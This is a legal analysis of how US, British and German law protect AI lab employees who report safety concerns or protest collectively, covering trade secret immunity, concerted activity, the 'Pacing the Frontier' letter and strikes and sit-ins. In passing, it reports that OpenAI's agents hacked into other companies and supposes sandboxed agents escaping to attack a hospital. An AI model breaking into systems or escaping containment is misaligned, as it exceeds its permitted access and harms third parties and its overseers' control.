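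The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. Timothy Loftus, a manager at the insurer Unum, took company documents and said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. In *Unum v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim at the outset because it could not yet tell what he had taken or whether he planned any other use for it. The immunity also refers only to trade secret law, so a company might sue for breach of contract over the same disclosure. The worker would then have to argue that public policy makes the contract unenforceable.

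### Describing a risk and taking the evidence

An employee who writes that a model failed a safety test for biological weapons knowledge reveals only that result. If she copies the full test records, she may also reveal dangerous questions and the company's research methods. If she copies the model's weights, whoever receives them can run the model, perhaps without its safeguards. She rarely needs the weights to prove her point, and taking them could create the danger she wants to prevent.

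Courts have sometimes excused workers who took documents, but they look at how much the worker took and why. Mary Cafasso copied almost 11 gigabytes of data from a General Dynamics subsidiary before she sued it for defrauding the government. In 2011, the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement, because she had taken far more than her case could justify. But in 2017, a federal court in San Diego let Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a bank there, argue that public policy excused his taking documents he thought showed wrongdoing. An AI researcher who saves one memo about a skipped test has a much better argument than one who downloads a whole code repository. The researcher could also give a government investigator the memo's title and location, so that the investigator's agency can demand it from the company.

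Taking files can also be a crime. Federal trade secret theft carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm. An employee who sends one document to a regulator and wants no money has a strong defence. Her defence would be weaker if she posted model weights online, where competitors could use them.

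An engineer's liability under computer crime law depends partly on how she obtained the files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who have permission to access information do not break the federal hacking statute by using it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who bypasses an access control cannot rely on that ruling, and section 1833(b) does not excuse unauthorised access. California's computer crime law is broader. The Ninth Circuit has held that it can cover someone who logs in with valid credentials and then takes data without permission.

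### What the labs' own policies promise

Of the five companies compared here, only OpenAI had made its full whistleblowing policy public as of June 2026, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. AIWI rates whether a policy is public, not how good it is, so this does not show that OpenAI treats whistleblowers better than the others do.

In the 12 January 2026 version of its policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and need not notify the company first. The policy lists regulators, law enforcement agencies, Congress and other public bodies, and mentions the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith. The policy defines AI safety concerns as risks of harm to customers, third parties or society, whether or not anyone has broken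 a law. It also covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and people who refuse to take part in misconduct, whom Grassley's bill leaves out.

The permission does not extend to the press or outside evaluators. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct, and it treats taking documents outside its systems as theft unless the law protects doing so. OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix for the European Union that the law there may sometimes protect public disclosure. In the announcement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) said current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures. According to NPR, one of the researchers dismissed in October says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

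Anthropic's position is harder to establish. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a non-public policy, and Transformer reported soon afterwards that Anthropic was about to publish one. In its June rating, AIWI did not count anything Anthropic had released by then as a full public policy. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. This promise went further than OpenAI's because it covered public criticism, but it did not permit anyone to reveal confidential information. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework, so an employee would need to confirm that the promise still applies.

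According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Alphabet's code of conduct covers staff at its subsidiary Google DeepMind, while Meta runs a reporting line and refers to a whistleblowing policy in its code. In its 2026 index, the institute judged the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but said that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Wynn-Williams's case supports that criticism.

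xAI has published the least. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees. In the safety framework that xAI (2026) published in June, "employee escalation" is one of several ways the company may learn of an incident. The framework names no outside body to which employees may take a concern, and it does not promise to protect those who do.

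An employee may struggle to enforce any of these promises. California courts sometimes treat a company's policies as part of an employment contract, but a signed agreement that employment is at will usually defeats a claim that the company needed a good reason to dismiss her. OpenAI's policy would probably be more useful as evidence in a retaliation case. If OpenAI dismissed her for a report that its policy allowed, the company would find it harder to argue that the report was a breach of confidence.

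## When does US labour law protect a collective protest about AI safety?

Federal labour law protects AI lab employees who protest together about their own interests as employees, such as pay, workload or danger at work, but probably not those who protest only about what AI might do to the public. People who sign an open letter usually disclose nothing that a whistleblower statute covers, so labour law may be their only federal protection.

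The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 applies to most private employers, whether or not their staff have a union. Section 7 gives employees the right to engage in "concerted activities" for collective bargaining "or other mutual aid or protection". Section 8(a)(1) forbids employers to interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use that right, so a company may not dismiss them for it. In *Washington Aluminum* (1962), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity*, seven machinists with no union walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, and the Supreme Court agreed with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) that the company had broken the law by firing them.

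### Who the Act leaves out

The *National Labor Relations Act* excludes supervisors and independent contractors from its definition of an employee. A supervisor is anyone who has authority to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such decisions, and who uses independent judgment in doing so. Any one of these powers is enough. In *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006), the National Labor Relations Board indicated that someone can be a supervisor if she spends as little as 10 to 15 per cent of her working time in that role. An employer that claims a worker is a supervisor has to prove it.

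The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, whom the Act does not mention, defining them as people who make and carry out the employer's policies at their own discretion. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Court counted a university's full-time professors as managers because they effectively decided what the university taught and to whom. But it accepted that engineers who lead project teams generally remain employees. A researcher who designs safety tests and reports the results is therefore probably not a manager, but one who sits on the committee that decides whether to release a model may be.

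Nobody has published a count of the senior researchers these rules exclude, and job titles don't help much because OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their technical employees simply "member of technical staff". The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories when it appeared in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). If every team leader supervises seven people, supervisors make up an eighth of the staff, and a rough estimate is that about 140 of the signatories would have no protection. The true share could be higher, because senior people may be more willing to sign.

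Who signed matters more than how many people signed. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Willison (2026) highlights. The Act would almost certainly not cover either of them. A company can generally dismiss a supervisor for joining her team's protest even when the Act protects the rest of the team, so the people whose names carry the most weight with the public may be the easiest to punish.

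The Act does not cover independent contractors who run their own business, such as a freelance red-teamer who sets her own hours and works for several labs. The Board looks at the actual working arrangement, so a data worker may still be covered if a lab calls her a contractor but manages her like an employee. The Act generally does not cover people who work abroad, such as Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

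### What makes a protest "concerted"

Under the Board's *Meyers Industries* decisions of the 1980s, activity is concerted if two or more employees act together, or if one employee acts with the authority of others, brings a group complaint to management, or tries to start group action. A petition with hundreds of signatures qualifies, even if the signatories work for rival companies, because the Act's definition of "employee" is not limited to the staff of one employer.

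The law may not protect an employee just because they complained in front of colleagues. In *Alstate Maintenance* (2019), an airport porter complained to his supervisor, with other porters present, that "we" had received no tip for a similar job the year before. The Board called this individual griping and said that using "the first-person plural pronoun" was not enough to make it concerted, as quoted in National Law Review. NLRB lawyers later applied that reasoning to a nurse who refused to share isolation gowns in 2020. She had discussed the gowns with a colleague, but the lawyers found no evidence that the two were preparing to act together.

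The Board overruled *Alstate* in 2023 and went back to weighing all the circumstances. The Board's current majority could restore the stricter rule, so an employee who speaks for colleagues would be wise to keep a written record that they asked her to.

### How far from the workplace can a protest go?

Concerted activity must also be for "mutual aid or protection". If an AI safety protest were unprotected, failure to meet this requirement would probably be the reason in most cases. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Union members at a Texas paper mill wanted to hand out a newsletter at the plant in their own time. One part urged readers to write to their legislators to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars compulsory union membership, to the Texas constitution. Another criticised the President's veto of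 an increase in the federal minimum wage and told readers to register to vote.

The company refused permission, arguing that the Act covers only disputes with an employer over something the employer can control. The Court rejected this argument by seven votes to two. It held that employees keep their protection when they try to improve their lot "through channels outside the immediate employee-employer relationship", including appeals to legislators. The mill's workers already earned more than the proposed minimum wage, but the Court allowed the Board to consider that a higher minimum tends to raise other wages.

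AI employees therefore don't lose protection merely because they write to Congress instead of their chief executive. But the Court also said that the connection with employees' interests at some point becomes "so attenuated" that the Act no longer applies, and that some speech may be "so purely political" that it falls outside the Act. It left the Board to decide case by case. As an example, it cited a Board decision that refused to protect a "purely political tract" at a Ford plant, even though any election may eventually affect people's jobs.

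### Concern for patients, concern for the public

The most damaging precedent for AI safety staff is the NLRB's *Orchard Park Health Care Center, Inc. d/b/a Waters of Orchard Park* (2004). During a heatwave in July 2002, a nursing home near Buffalo sent four residents to hospital in four days. Kathleen Reed, a nursing assistant who felt ill herself, and Carol Gunnersen, the nurse in charge, rang a state hotline for patient care. Reed pretended to be a resident's relative and said that staff had no water, that several residents were dehydrated and that she was very hot. The home suspended both women and then dismissed Reed.

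The Board agreed that the call was concerted, because the women had made it together, but dismissed the case by three votes to two. The majority held that the women had acted for the patients and not for themselves. It relied partly on Gunnersen's testimony that the call "wasn't for working conditions", and partly on the fact that Reed had posed as a relative, which a worker complaining about her own job would have had no reason to do. The majority commended both women for what they had done.

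Ronald Meisburg, a Board member who agreed with the majority, wrote that the Act "is not a general whistleblowers' statute". He compared the patients' well-being to a factory's product, which workers may care about but which is not a condition of their employment. A lab could use the same comparison against its researchers, whose product is a model.

The two dissenters replied that caring for patients was the women's job, so conditions that endangered patients were also working conditions. They cited *NLRB v. Parr Lance Ambulance Service* (1983), in which a federal appeals court protected an ambulance crew who refused to take out a poorly equipped vehicle. They also cited the law professor Cynthia Estlund, who argues that employees act for mutual aid whenever they express shared concerns about how their work affects the world. Estlund's view would protect nearly every AI safety protest, but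 the dissenters mentioned it only in a footnote, as something "one could argue".

The dissent's account seems closer to what happened, since Reed had asked to go home sick and told the hotline that staff had no water. Employers will cite the majority opinion, but AI employees can also use parts of it. It accepted an earlier ruling that protected nurses who complained about their own staffing levels and the effect on patients. It also said the Act could have protected a complaint that the employees' own thirst was stopping them from caring for anyone. A safety researcher could follow that pattern by complaining that her team has too little time or too few people to test a model properly.

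### Political messages at work

A Home Depot employee in New Brighton, Minnesota, wrote "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, on a work apron and refused to remove it. In 2024 the Board held that the Act protected the message. The law firm Duane Morris explains that the Board did so because employees had also been raising concerns as a group about racial mistreatment at the store, including the vandalism of Black History Month displays. The Board therefore treated the letters as part of a workplace complaint.

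The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, vacated that decision on 6 November 2025 and sent the case back, according to Proskauer, another law firm. It held that the Board had wrongly rejected the company's defence of "special circumstances", which lets an employer restrict even protected messages if it has a strong enough business reason. Riots had broken out in the area, and looters had hit another Home Depot nearby. The court accepted that the company wanted to protect its staff and keep an "apolitical face" towards customers, according to Saul Ewing.

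The judges avoided some contested parts of the Board's decision, according to Law360's *Takeaways From 8th Circ. Ruling On Worker's 'BLM' Display*. They did not settle how closely a political message must relate to a complaint about work. The ruling does not bind courts in California, and a lab would struggle to rely on it against researchers who never meet customers.

In a case closer to the AI industry, Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a protest at its headquarters over its sale of Azure cloud services to the Israeli government. The NLRB's Division of Advice, which advises regional offices on difficult cases, concluded in a memo that the dismissals were lawful because the protest had too little connection with workplace concerns. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Advice Memo Clears Employer In Political Protest Firings* (2026) reports that the protest invitation did not otherwise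 suggest that the event was about working conditions. The memo is legal advice, not a ruling by the Board. Still, in Law360's *Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections For Political Protest*, experts said it illustrated the "uphill battle" workers face when they campaign for social and political causes.

### The Board and its General Counsel in 2026

An employee must file a charge with one of the Board's regional offices within six months; she cannot sue under the Act. The General Counsel, Crystal Carey, then decides whether to prosecute. Courts generally cannot review a refusal, so Carey can end a case based on her own reading of the law before any Board member sees it.

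A 2024 Board decision protects activity that has "an objective" the Act covers, even if other objectives matter more to the people involved. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, Carey indicated in a footnote to the Microsoft memo that she would ask the Board to overturn that decision. Overturning it would hurt AI employees badly, because many of their protests combine concerns about their own work with much larger concerns about everyone else.

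The Board now has the votes to agree with her. The Senate confirmed James Macy on 7 August 2026, which gave Republicans three of the four sitting members, according to Troutman's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026). The other two Republicans are James Murphy and Scott Mayer, and the only Democrat is David Prouty. The Board traditionally needs three votes to overturn precedent, so *McLaren Macomb* is also at greater risk.

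On 23 September the new majority made its first significant change, in *Lion Elastomers*, a case about employees who behave badly during an otherwise protected protest. The Board returned to a standard under which a company is not liable if it shows it would have imposed the same discipline anyway. Prouty accused his colleagues of using a court ruling to "overrule substantive precedent", according to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026). But Legal 500's *NLRB Returns To Mixed-Motive Standard For Punishment Of Employee Misconduct* (2026) warns employers not to assume that other precedents will be overturned as easily, since the Board relied mainly on procedural grounds.

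### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter appeared on 28 July 2026. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

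Staff at those two companies therefore risked little by signing. But a company can change its position, and employees elsewhere might sign something similar without their employer's approval.

The letter was clearly concerted, and *Eastex* allows appeals to government. One argument that it also served "mutual aid or protection" is that the staff share the danger. A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face and another company, Modal Labs (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The people who run such systems have an obvious interest in keeping them under control. But if the fear is of a catastrophe that would harm everybody, lab employees face it as members of the public, not because of their jobs.

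A better argument is that the letter concerns the signatories' own work. "Automated AI development" means machines doing the work that AI researchers do now. How fast the labs automate research will affect how many researchers they need and what those researchers do. If dockworkers petitioned Congress to slow the automation of ports, few people would doubt that they were protecting their interests as employees. The connection between the letter and the signatories' jobs is at least as direct as the one in *Eastex* between a minimum wage and workers who already earned more than that.

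A lab would answer that the signatories asked for national and international policy on a technology, and that their request did not mention pay, jobs or conditions. It would cite *Waters of Orchard Park* and the Microsoft memo. It could add that Amodei's signature makes the letter look more like an industry asking for regulation than workers defending themselves. This point is weaker than it sounds, because *Eastex* does not require a dispute with the employer.

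Carey would probably decline to prosecute a company that dismissed someone for signing this letter, and the present Board would probably support her reasoning. The signatories would have had a much better case if they had added a sincere paragraph about their own jobs.

### How different facts would change the answer

Suppose instead that engineers who run dangerous evaluations ask their company to improve its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it tests agents. If they complain only that an escaped agent could attack a hospital, they are in much the same position as Reed and Gunnersen. If they say that two people on a night shift cannot monitor so many agents, and that the company will blame those two when an agent escapes, they are complaining about staffing and discipline, and the Act should protect that complaint even if they also care about the hospital. Of these protests,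 this one is the most likely to be protected, and it may also be the easiest for a manager to act on.

A demand that the company pause a training run is harder to protect because it concerns what the company makes and when, much like the demand that Microsoft end its Azure contracts. Employees would need to show a real connection to their work, such as months of excessive hours or a safety team that cannot finish its tests before the next model arrives. Under the 2024 decision that Carey opposes, one work-related objective could be enough, even if most of the employees joined because they feared for humanity. If the Board overturns that decision, a company could argue that fear for humanity was the protest's real purpose. In either case, refusing to work until the company agrees is riskier than signing a petition.

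A post by one person has the weakest case for protection, because it may not be concerted at all. thezvi collected several posts by the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October. Mikita Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. This looks like a personal opinion and does not concern his working conditions. Jasmine Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which she guessed was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. Her post is more plausibly concerted, since it promoted something she and her colleagues had done together, but its subject is no closer to their working conditions than the letter's.

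Labs often tolerate such posts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that researchers can have considerable freedom to discuss their work and the AI race in public. That freedom comes from their bargaining power, and an at-will employer can withdraw it.

### California's law on political activity

California law offers employees separate protection, which may suit "Pacing the Frontier" better than federal labour law does. Section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to make or enforce any rule or policy that prevents employees from taking part in politics, or that tends to control or direct their political activities. Section 1102 forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to make employees follow, or refrain from, a particular course of political action. An employee can sue for damages without waiting for an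 official to take up her case.

These sections do not require employees to act together, or their activity to relate to their working conditions. They also do not exclude supervisors or managers, so a senior researcher whom the federal Act leaves out may be able to use them. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court read "political activity" to include supporting a cause as well as a candidate. Signing a letter that asks the US government to change its AI policy should qualify as political activity.

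The employee must still show that the company acted because of her politics. In *Couch v. Morgan Stanley* (2016), a financial adviser who had won a seat on a county board lost his claim because the firm objected to the demands of a second full-time job, not to his views. A lab could say that it dismissed a researcher for campaigning during working hours or for claiming to speak on its behalf. The sections also do not excuse an employee who reveals confidential information, even if her reasons are political.

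A company could also argue that one dismissal is neither a "policy" under section 1101 nor a "threat" under section 1102. The employee can answer that firing one person for her politics shows everyone else what the policy is and what will happen if they break it. That seems right, though her case would be stronger with a written rule or a warning from her manager.

What counts as political is less clear when employees address their own company. Wang's post about a petition to the government easily fits the California law. Another of the three, Tomek Korbak, posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". A court might see that as a political statement about AI, or equally as an employee's complaint about his employer, which these sections do not protect.

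## Which forms of protest can still cost an employee the job?

A US employer can usually dismiss employees who occupy its premises, refuse part of their work while staying on the job, or strike repeatedly for short periods, even if federal labour law protects the subject of their protest. It can also dismiss them for some public attacks on its product. A single group walkout is much safer, although the company may then hire permanent replacements. British and German law mainly protects strikes that a union organises over the workers' own terms of employment.

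The National Labor Relations Act contains few rules on methods of protest, so most of them come from court decisions.

| Method | Does the Act usually protect it? | Leading case |
|---|---|---|
| A single walkout without notice | Yes | *Washington Aluminum* (1962) |
| Repeated short strikes | No, if they follow one plan | *Briggs-Stratton* (1949) |
| Refusing some tasks while staying at work | No | *Montgomery Ward* (8th Circuit, 1946) |
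| Occupying premises | No | *Fansteel* (1939) |
| Attacking the product in public | Only if the attack is tied to a labour dispute and is not too disloyal | *Jefferson Standard* (1953) |
| Bargaining separately from a recognised union | No | *Emporium Capwell* (1975) |

### Walking out together

The machinists in *Washington Aluminum* left their cold workshop without telling the company what they wanted, breaking a company rule against leaving without the foreman's permission. The US Supreme Court held that breaking the rule was not a justifiable "cause" for dismissal and that the men did not have to make a demand first. A team of AI evaluators who walked out over dangerous understaffing would probably have the same protection.

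Employees who walk out in protest must take reasonable care not to cause immediate damage. In *Marshall Car Wheel* (1955), a federal appeals court refused to protect foundry workers who walked out while molten iron was still in the furnace. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the Supreme Court let a company sue a union whose drivers had stopped work with wet concrete in their trucks. Engineers who monitor AI agents on a live network could likewise lose their protection, and cause the kind of accident they feared, if they left without stopping the agents or handing over to someone else.

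Even strikers whom the Act protects may not get their jobs back. Since *Mackay Radio* (1938), employers have been allowed to permanently replace "economic strikers", who strike for better pay, hours or conditions. The NLRB's guide to the right to strike explains that these strikers remain employees and that the company cannot discharge them. But a striker whose job has gone to someone else may have to wait for a suitable vacancy. A company can neither discharge nor permanently replace people who strike over an unfair labour practice, such as the illegal dismissal of a colleague.

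Permanent replacement is probably a smaller threat to senior AI researchers than to most workers. According to an essay on OnLabor, a labour law blog, a full strike is likely to last a long time unless the strikers are highly skilled and therefore hard to replace. Few people can train a frontier model, but a lab could quickly replace striking data workers.

### Short strikes and refused tasks

The Act protects full strikes but not partial or intermittent ones (Landry, 2016, *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*). The Supreme Court refused to treat intermittent strikes as protected in *Briggs-Stratton*, where a union had called more than two dozen surprise meetings during working hours. Each short strike disrupts the employer but costs workers little pay and carries little risk of permanent replacement, according to JD Supra's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance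 of the Same Goal*.

Employees can lose protection after only a few walkouts. Walmart workers walked out in October 2012, in November 2012 and again in May and June 2013, with about 60 to 130 people taking part each time (Labor Notes, *Walmart NLRB Decision Doesn't Change Intermittent Strike Rules*). In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board held that Walmart could discipline those who joined the 2013 strike. This included employees striking for the first time, because the Board looked at the organisers' overall plan (Labor Relations Update, 2019).

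If safety staff walked out for an afternoon at every model launch to demand more testing time, a lab would probably compare them to the Walmart strikers. They would be safer holding one longer strike, or walking out over separate events without planning the walkouts as a series.

An employee who stays at work but refuses certain tasks has less legal protection than one who walks out. In *Montgomery Ward*, staff in Kansas City refused to process orders from a Chicago plant whose workers were on strike. The Eighth Circuit held that they could strike or do their jobs, but could not stay at work on terms they set themselves.

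This rule could apply to the "research strikes" that Google DeepMind staff have discussed, in which they would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. A US researcher who ran her usual experiments but refused to improve Gemini would be engaging in a partial strike, and Google could probably dismiss her for it. She would have more protection if she and her colleagues stopped working altogether.

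### Stopping work because of abnormal danger

Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 provides that employees are not on strike if they stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment". They can therefore stop even if their union has agreed to a no-strike clause. The National Labor Relations Board has held that an employer may not permanently replace them. A Michigan Law Review note, *Status of a Walkout Prompted by Health Reasons*, describes workers who walked out of a factory's buffing room after a blower failed to carry away dust. The Board protected them despite a no-strike clause, though it treated the walkout as concerted activity and not as a strike.

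In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court said a union that relies on section 502 needs "ascertainable, objective evidence" of abnormal danger, so an honest fear is not enough. The miners in that case had refused to work under foremen who had falsified records of the airflow underground. An AI researcher could perhaps meet this test if her company stored live pathogens carelessly in the laboratory where she worked.

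She would struggle to meet this standard by citing a model's danger to the public. The statute refers to conditions at the employees' own workplace, and neither an agent that might attack a distant hospital nor a catastrophe that would threaten everyone equally makes the lab's office dangerous. The danger would also have to be abnormal, and the company would argue that her evidence was a disputed forecast, not an objective fact like a falsified airflow record.

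### Occupying the premises

In *Fansteel*, about 95 employees seized two important buildings at a metal plant near Chicago in February 1937 and held them for nine days, until sheriff's deputies drove them out with tear gas. The company had broken labour law by refusing to bargain and by planting a spy in the union. The Supreme Court still let the company fire the occupiers, because the company's violations did not entitle them to seize its property.

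A short, peaceful stoppage on company property can keep its protection. The Board considers how long employees stayed, whether they stopped others from working, whether the company offered to hear their complaint and whether it told them to leave, among other things. In *Quietflex* (2005), the Board held that workers who gathered in a company car park for about 12 hours stayed too long to keep their protection. Spending an hour in the lobby to deliver a petition is therefore much safer than spending a day in an executive's office.

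### The Google sit-ins of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees in New York and Sunnyvale, California, held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In Sunnyvale, more than a dozen employees went to the floor where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had his office, according to a judge's account in Legal Newsline. When security told them to move, about ten left. Five stayed and read their demands over a livestream until police arrested them that evening. Police also arrested four in New York.

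Google dismissed 28 people the next day, according to TRT World's *Google fires dozens of employees for protesting its ties with Israel*. The protest group said some of them had not directly taken part. Reuters' *Ex-Google workers say firings for protesting Israel contract were illegal* (2024) reports that a complaint to the NLRB later put the total at about 50.

The five who refused to leave the executive floor would have the most difficulty with *Fansteel*. Those who left when security told them to, or who never went in, have a much stronger argument that their method of protest was protected, but they would still have to show that the protest concerned their interests as employees.

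Nine former employees also brought a proposed class action under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. They say Google punished them for opposing its treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim staff. In September 2025, a federal judge in California let that claim go ahead but dismissed some state and city claims, according to HR Dive. Google had argued that the protest was too disruptive to deserve protection, but the judge held that she needed more facts to decide. The NLRB charge was still open then, and neither case has produced a reported ruling on whether the dismissals were lawful. AI safety protesters could not normally use Title VII, because a complaint about a dangerous model is not a complaint about discrimination.

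### The Microsoft protests

At least seven Microsoft employees lost their jobs over protests in 2025 against the company's work for Israel. Two had interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event in April. A third, engineer Joe Lopez, interrupted chief executive Satya Nadella at a conference in May, as LeadDev describes.

Microsoft dismissed four more employees in August after protests on its premises, including two who had joined a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith, according to The National's *Microsoft fires four workers after protests against its ties to Israel* (2025). Police arrested seven people at the sit-in, including former employees and members of the public, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft fires 2 employees arrested during pro-Palestine protest*.

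No ruling on these seven dismissals has been reported. A separate May 2025 charge against Microsoft alleges retaliation for concerted activity. The NLRB docket, *Microsoft Corporation* (2025), lists the charge as open and names Crystal Carey, now the Board's General Counsel, as one of the company's lawyers.

The two dismissals in the Division of Advice's July 2026 memo came earlier, after a lunchtime vigil in October 2024 that O'Brien (2024) reported in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza*. The organisers held the vigil on company property after security had repeatedly asked them to move nearby. The Division told the regional office to dismiss the charge unless the employees withdrew it, according to NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026). It based this on the subject of the protest, so it did not need to decide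 whether the organisers would have lost their protection anyway by refusing to move.

The Google and Microsoft protests were about military contracts and the war in Gaza, not catastrophic risk from AI. But the rules on occupying buildings don't depend on the cause, so employees who staged a sit-in to stop a training run would also risk losing their jobs.

An open letter is a much milder form of protest, but employees dismissed over one aren't guaranteed a remedy either. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers over a letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. The NLRB took up their case in 2024 but dropped it in February 2026, after another federal agency decided that SpaceX was covered by the labour law for railways and airlines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026). That law has no equivalent protection for such a letter.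 SpaceX acquired xAI in the same month and could try this argument against xAI's staff, though chatbot development doesn't easily fit a law for railways and airlines.

### Attacking the company's product

The disloyalty doctrine comes from *Jefferson Standard*. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets saying that the station's programmes were poor and that it treated Charlotte as a "second-class city". The leaflets did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court allowed the station to dismiss the technicians because they had attacked its product without connecting the attack to their working conditions.

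Mentioning the labour dispute may not be enough to protect employees who publicly attack their employer's product. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), employees of a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise in Minneapolis wanted paid sick leave. They put up posters showing two identical sandwiches, one supposedly made by a healthy worker and the other by a sick one, and asked customers whether they could tell the difference. The franchise dismissed six of them. The Eighth Circuit ruled for the company, holding that a sufficiently disloyal attack on a product loses protection even if it relates to a labour dispute and the workers have no malicious motive. The court also found the posters misleading.

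*MikLin* is a serious problem for AI safety staff. They can best bring a protest within the Act by complaining about their own work, for instance that they have too little time to test a model. But if they say this publicly, they also tell customers that the model may be unsafe, much as the sandwich workers did with their product.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been more generous to employees. In *Sierra Publishing v. NLRB* (1989), it protected newspaper employees who had written to advertisers about a labour dispute and the paper's decline. A researcher in San Francisco therefore has a better chance of protection than one in Minneapolis, especially if she explains the staffing problem, states only what she can prove and does not urge customers to leave.

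There is a reasonable case for the doctrine when employees disparage television programming to gain an advantage in pay talks, since the employer loses business and the public learns little. The case is much weaker when employees give a true warning about a product that could injure people. *MikLin* gives too little weight to that difference, although employers need some protection against false alarms.

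### Acting without the union

Employees with a recognised union can lose protection by trying to bargain without it. In *Emporium Capwell*, workers at a San Francisco department store believed that it discriminated against Black employees. Their union began a formal grievance, but several of them thought this was too slow. They demanded to speak to the company's president, and two of them kept picketing the store after a warning. The store fired those two, and the Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect them, because only the union could bargain with the store on the employees' behalf.

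This rule has little effect at the leading US labs today, since their researchers generally have no union. If they formed one, safety researchers who wanted stricter testing than their colleagues did could no longer negotiate separately with management. They could still speak publicly or raise their concern with the union.

### Strikes in Britain

British workers who strike generally break their employment contracts. The law protects them against dismissal if a union organised the action lawfully, which requires a postal ballot, notice to the employer and a "trade dispute". The dispute must be with their own employer and relate "wholly or mainly" to matters such as pay, working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. Union members who walk out spontaneously, as the machinists did in *Washington Aluminum*, usually cannot claim unfair dismissal if the union has not authorised the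 action.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 made it easier to strike lawfully. Since February 2026, unions have had to give ten days' notice instead of 14, and a successful ballot has lasted for 12 months instead of six. The Act also removed the rule that generally ended strikers' protection from dismissal after 12 weeks. It kept the ballot and trade dispute requirements, so it did not legalise strikes over AI policy in general.

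*BBC v Hearn* (1977) is the most useful precedent for AI staff. A broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work. But in *Universe Tankships* (1983), Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn a dispute unrelated to working conditions into a trade dispute merely by demanding a contract term about it.

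A strike to make Google cancel its military contracts would probably fail this test. A strike for a personal right to refuse military projects has a better chance, because that right would determine what work each employee has to do. British law also covers action short of a strike if it meets the same conditions, so a research strike could be lawful in London but unprotected in California. Google could still withhold pay from employees who did only part of their jobs.

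Britain also has a broader rule on danger than section 502. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer may not dismiss an employee for taking appropriate steps to protect "himself or other persons" from a danger the employee reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public. An engineer who refused to release an agent that was about to attack a hospital could use this argument, but a researcher who expects a catastrophe in several years would probably fail to show that the danger is imminent.

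### Political strikes in Germany

German courts derive the right to strike from the constitution's protection of freedom of association. A union must lead the strike, and the strike must seek something that a collective agreement can regulate. Berlin's labour courts applied these rules when they upheld the delivery company Gorillas' dismissals of couriers who had joined a 2021 strike that no union led.

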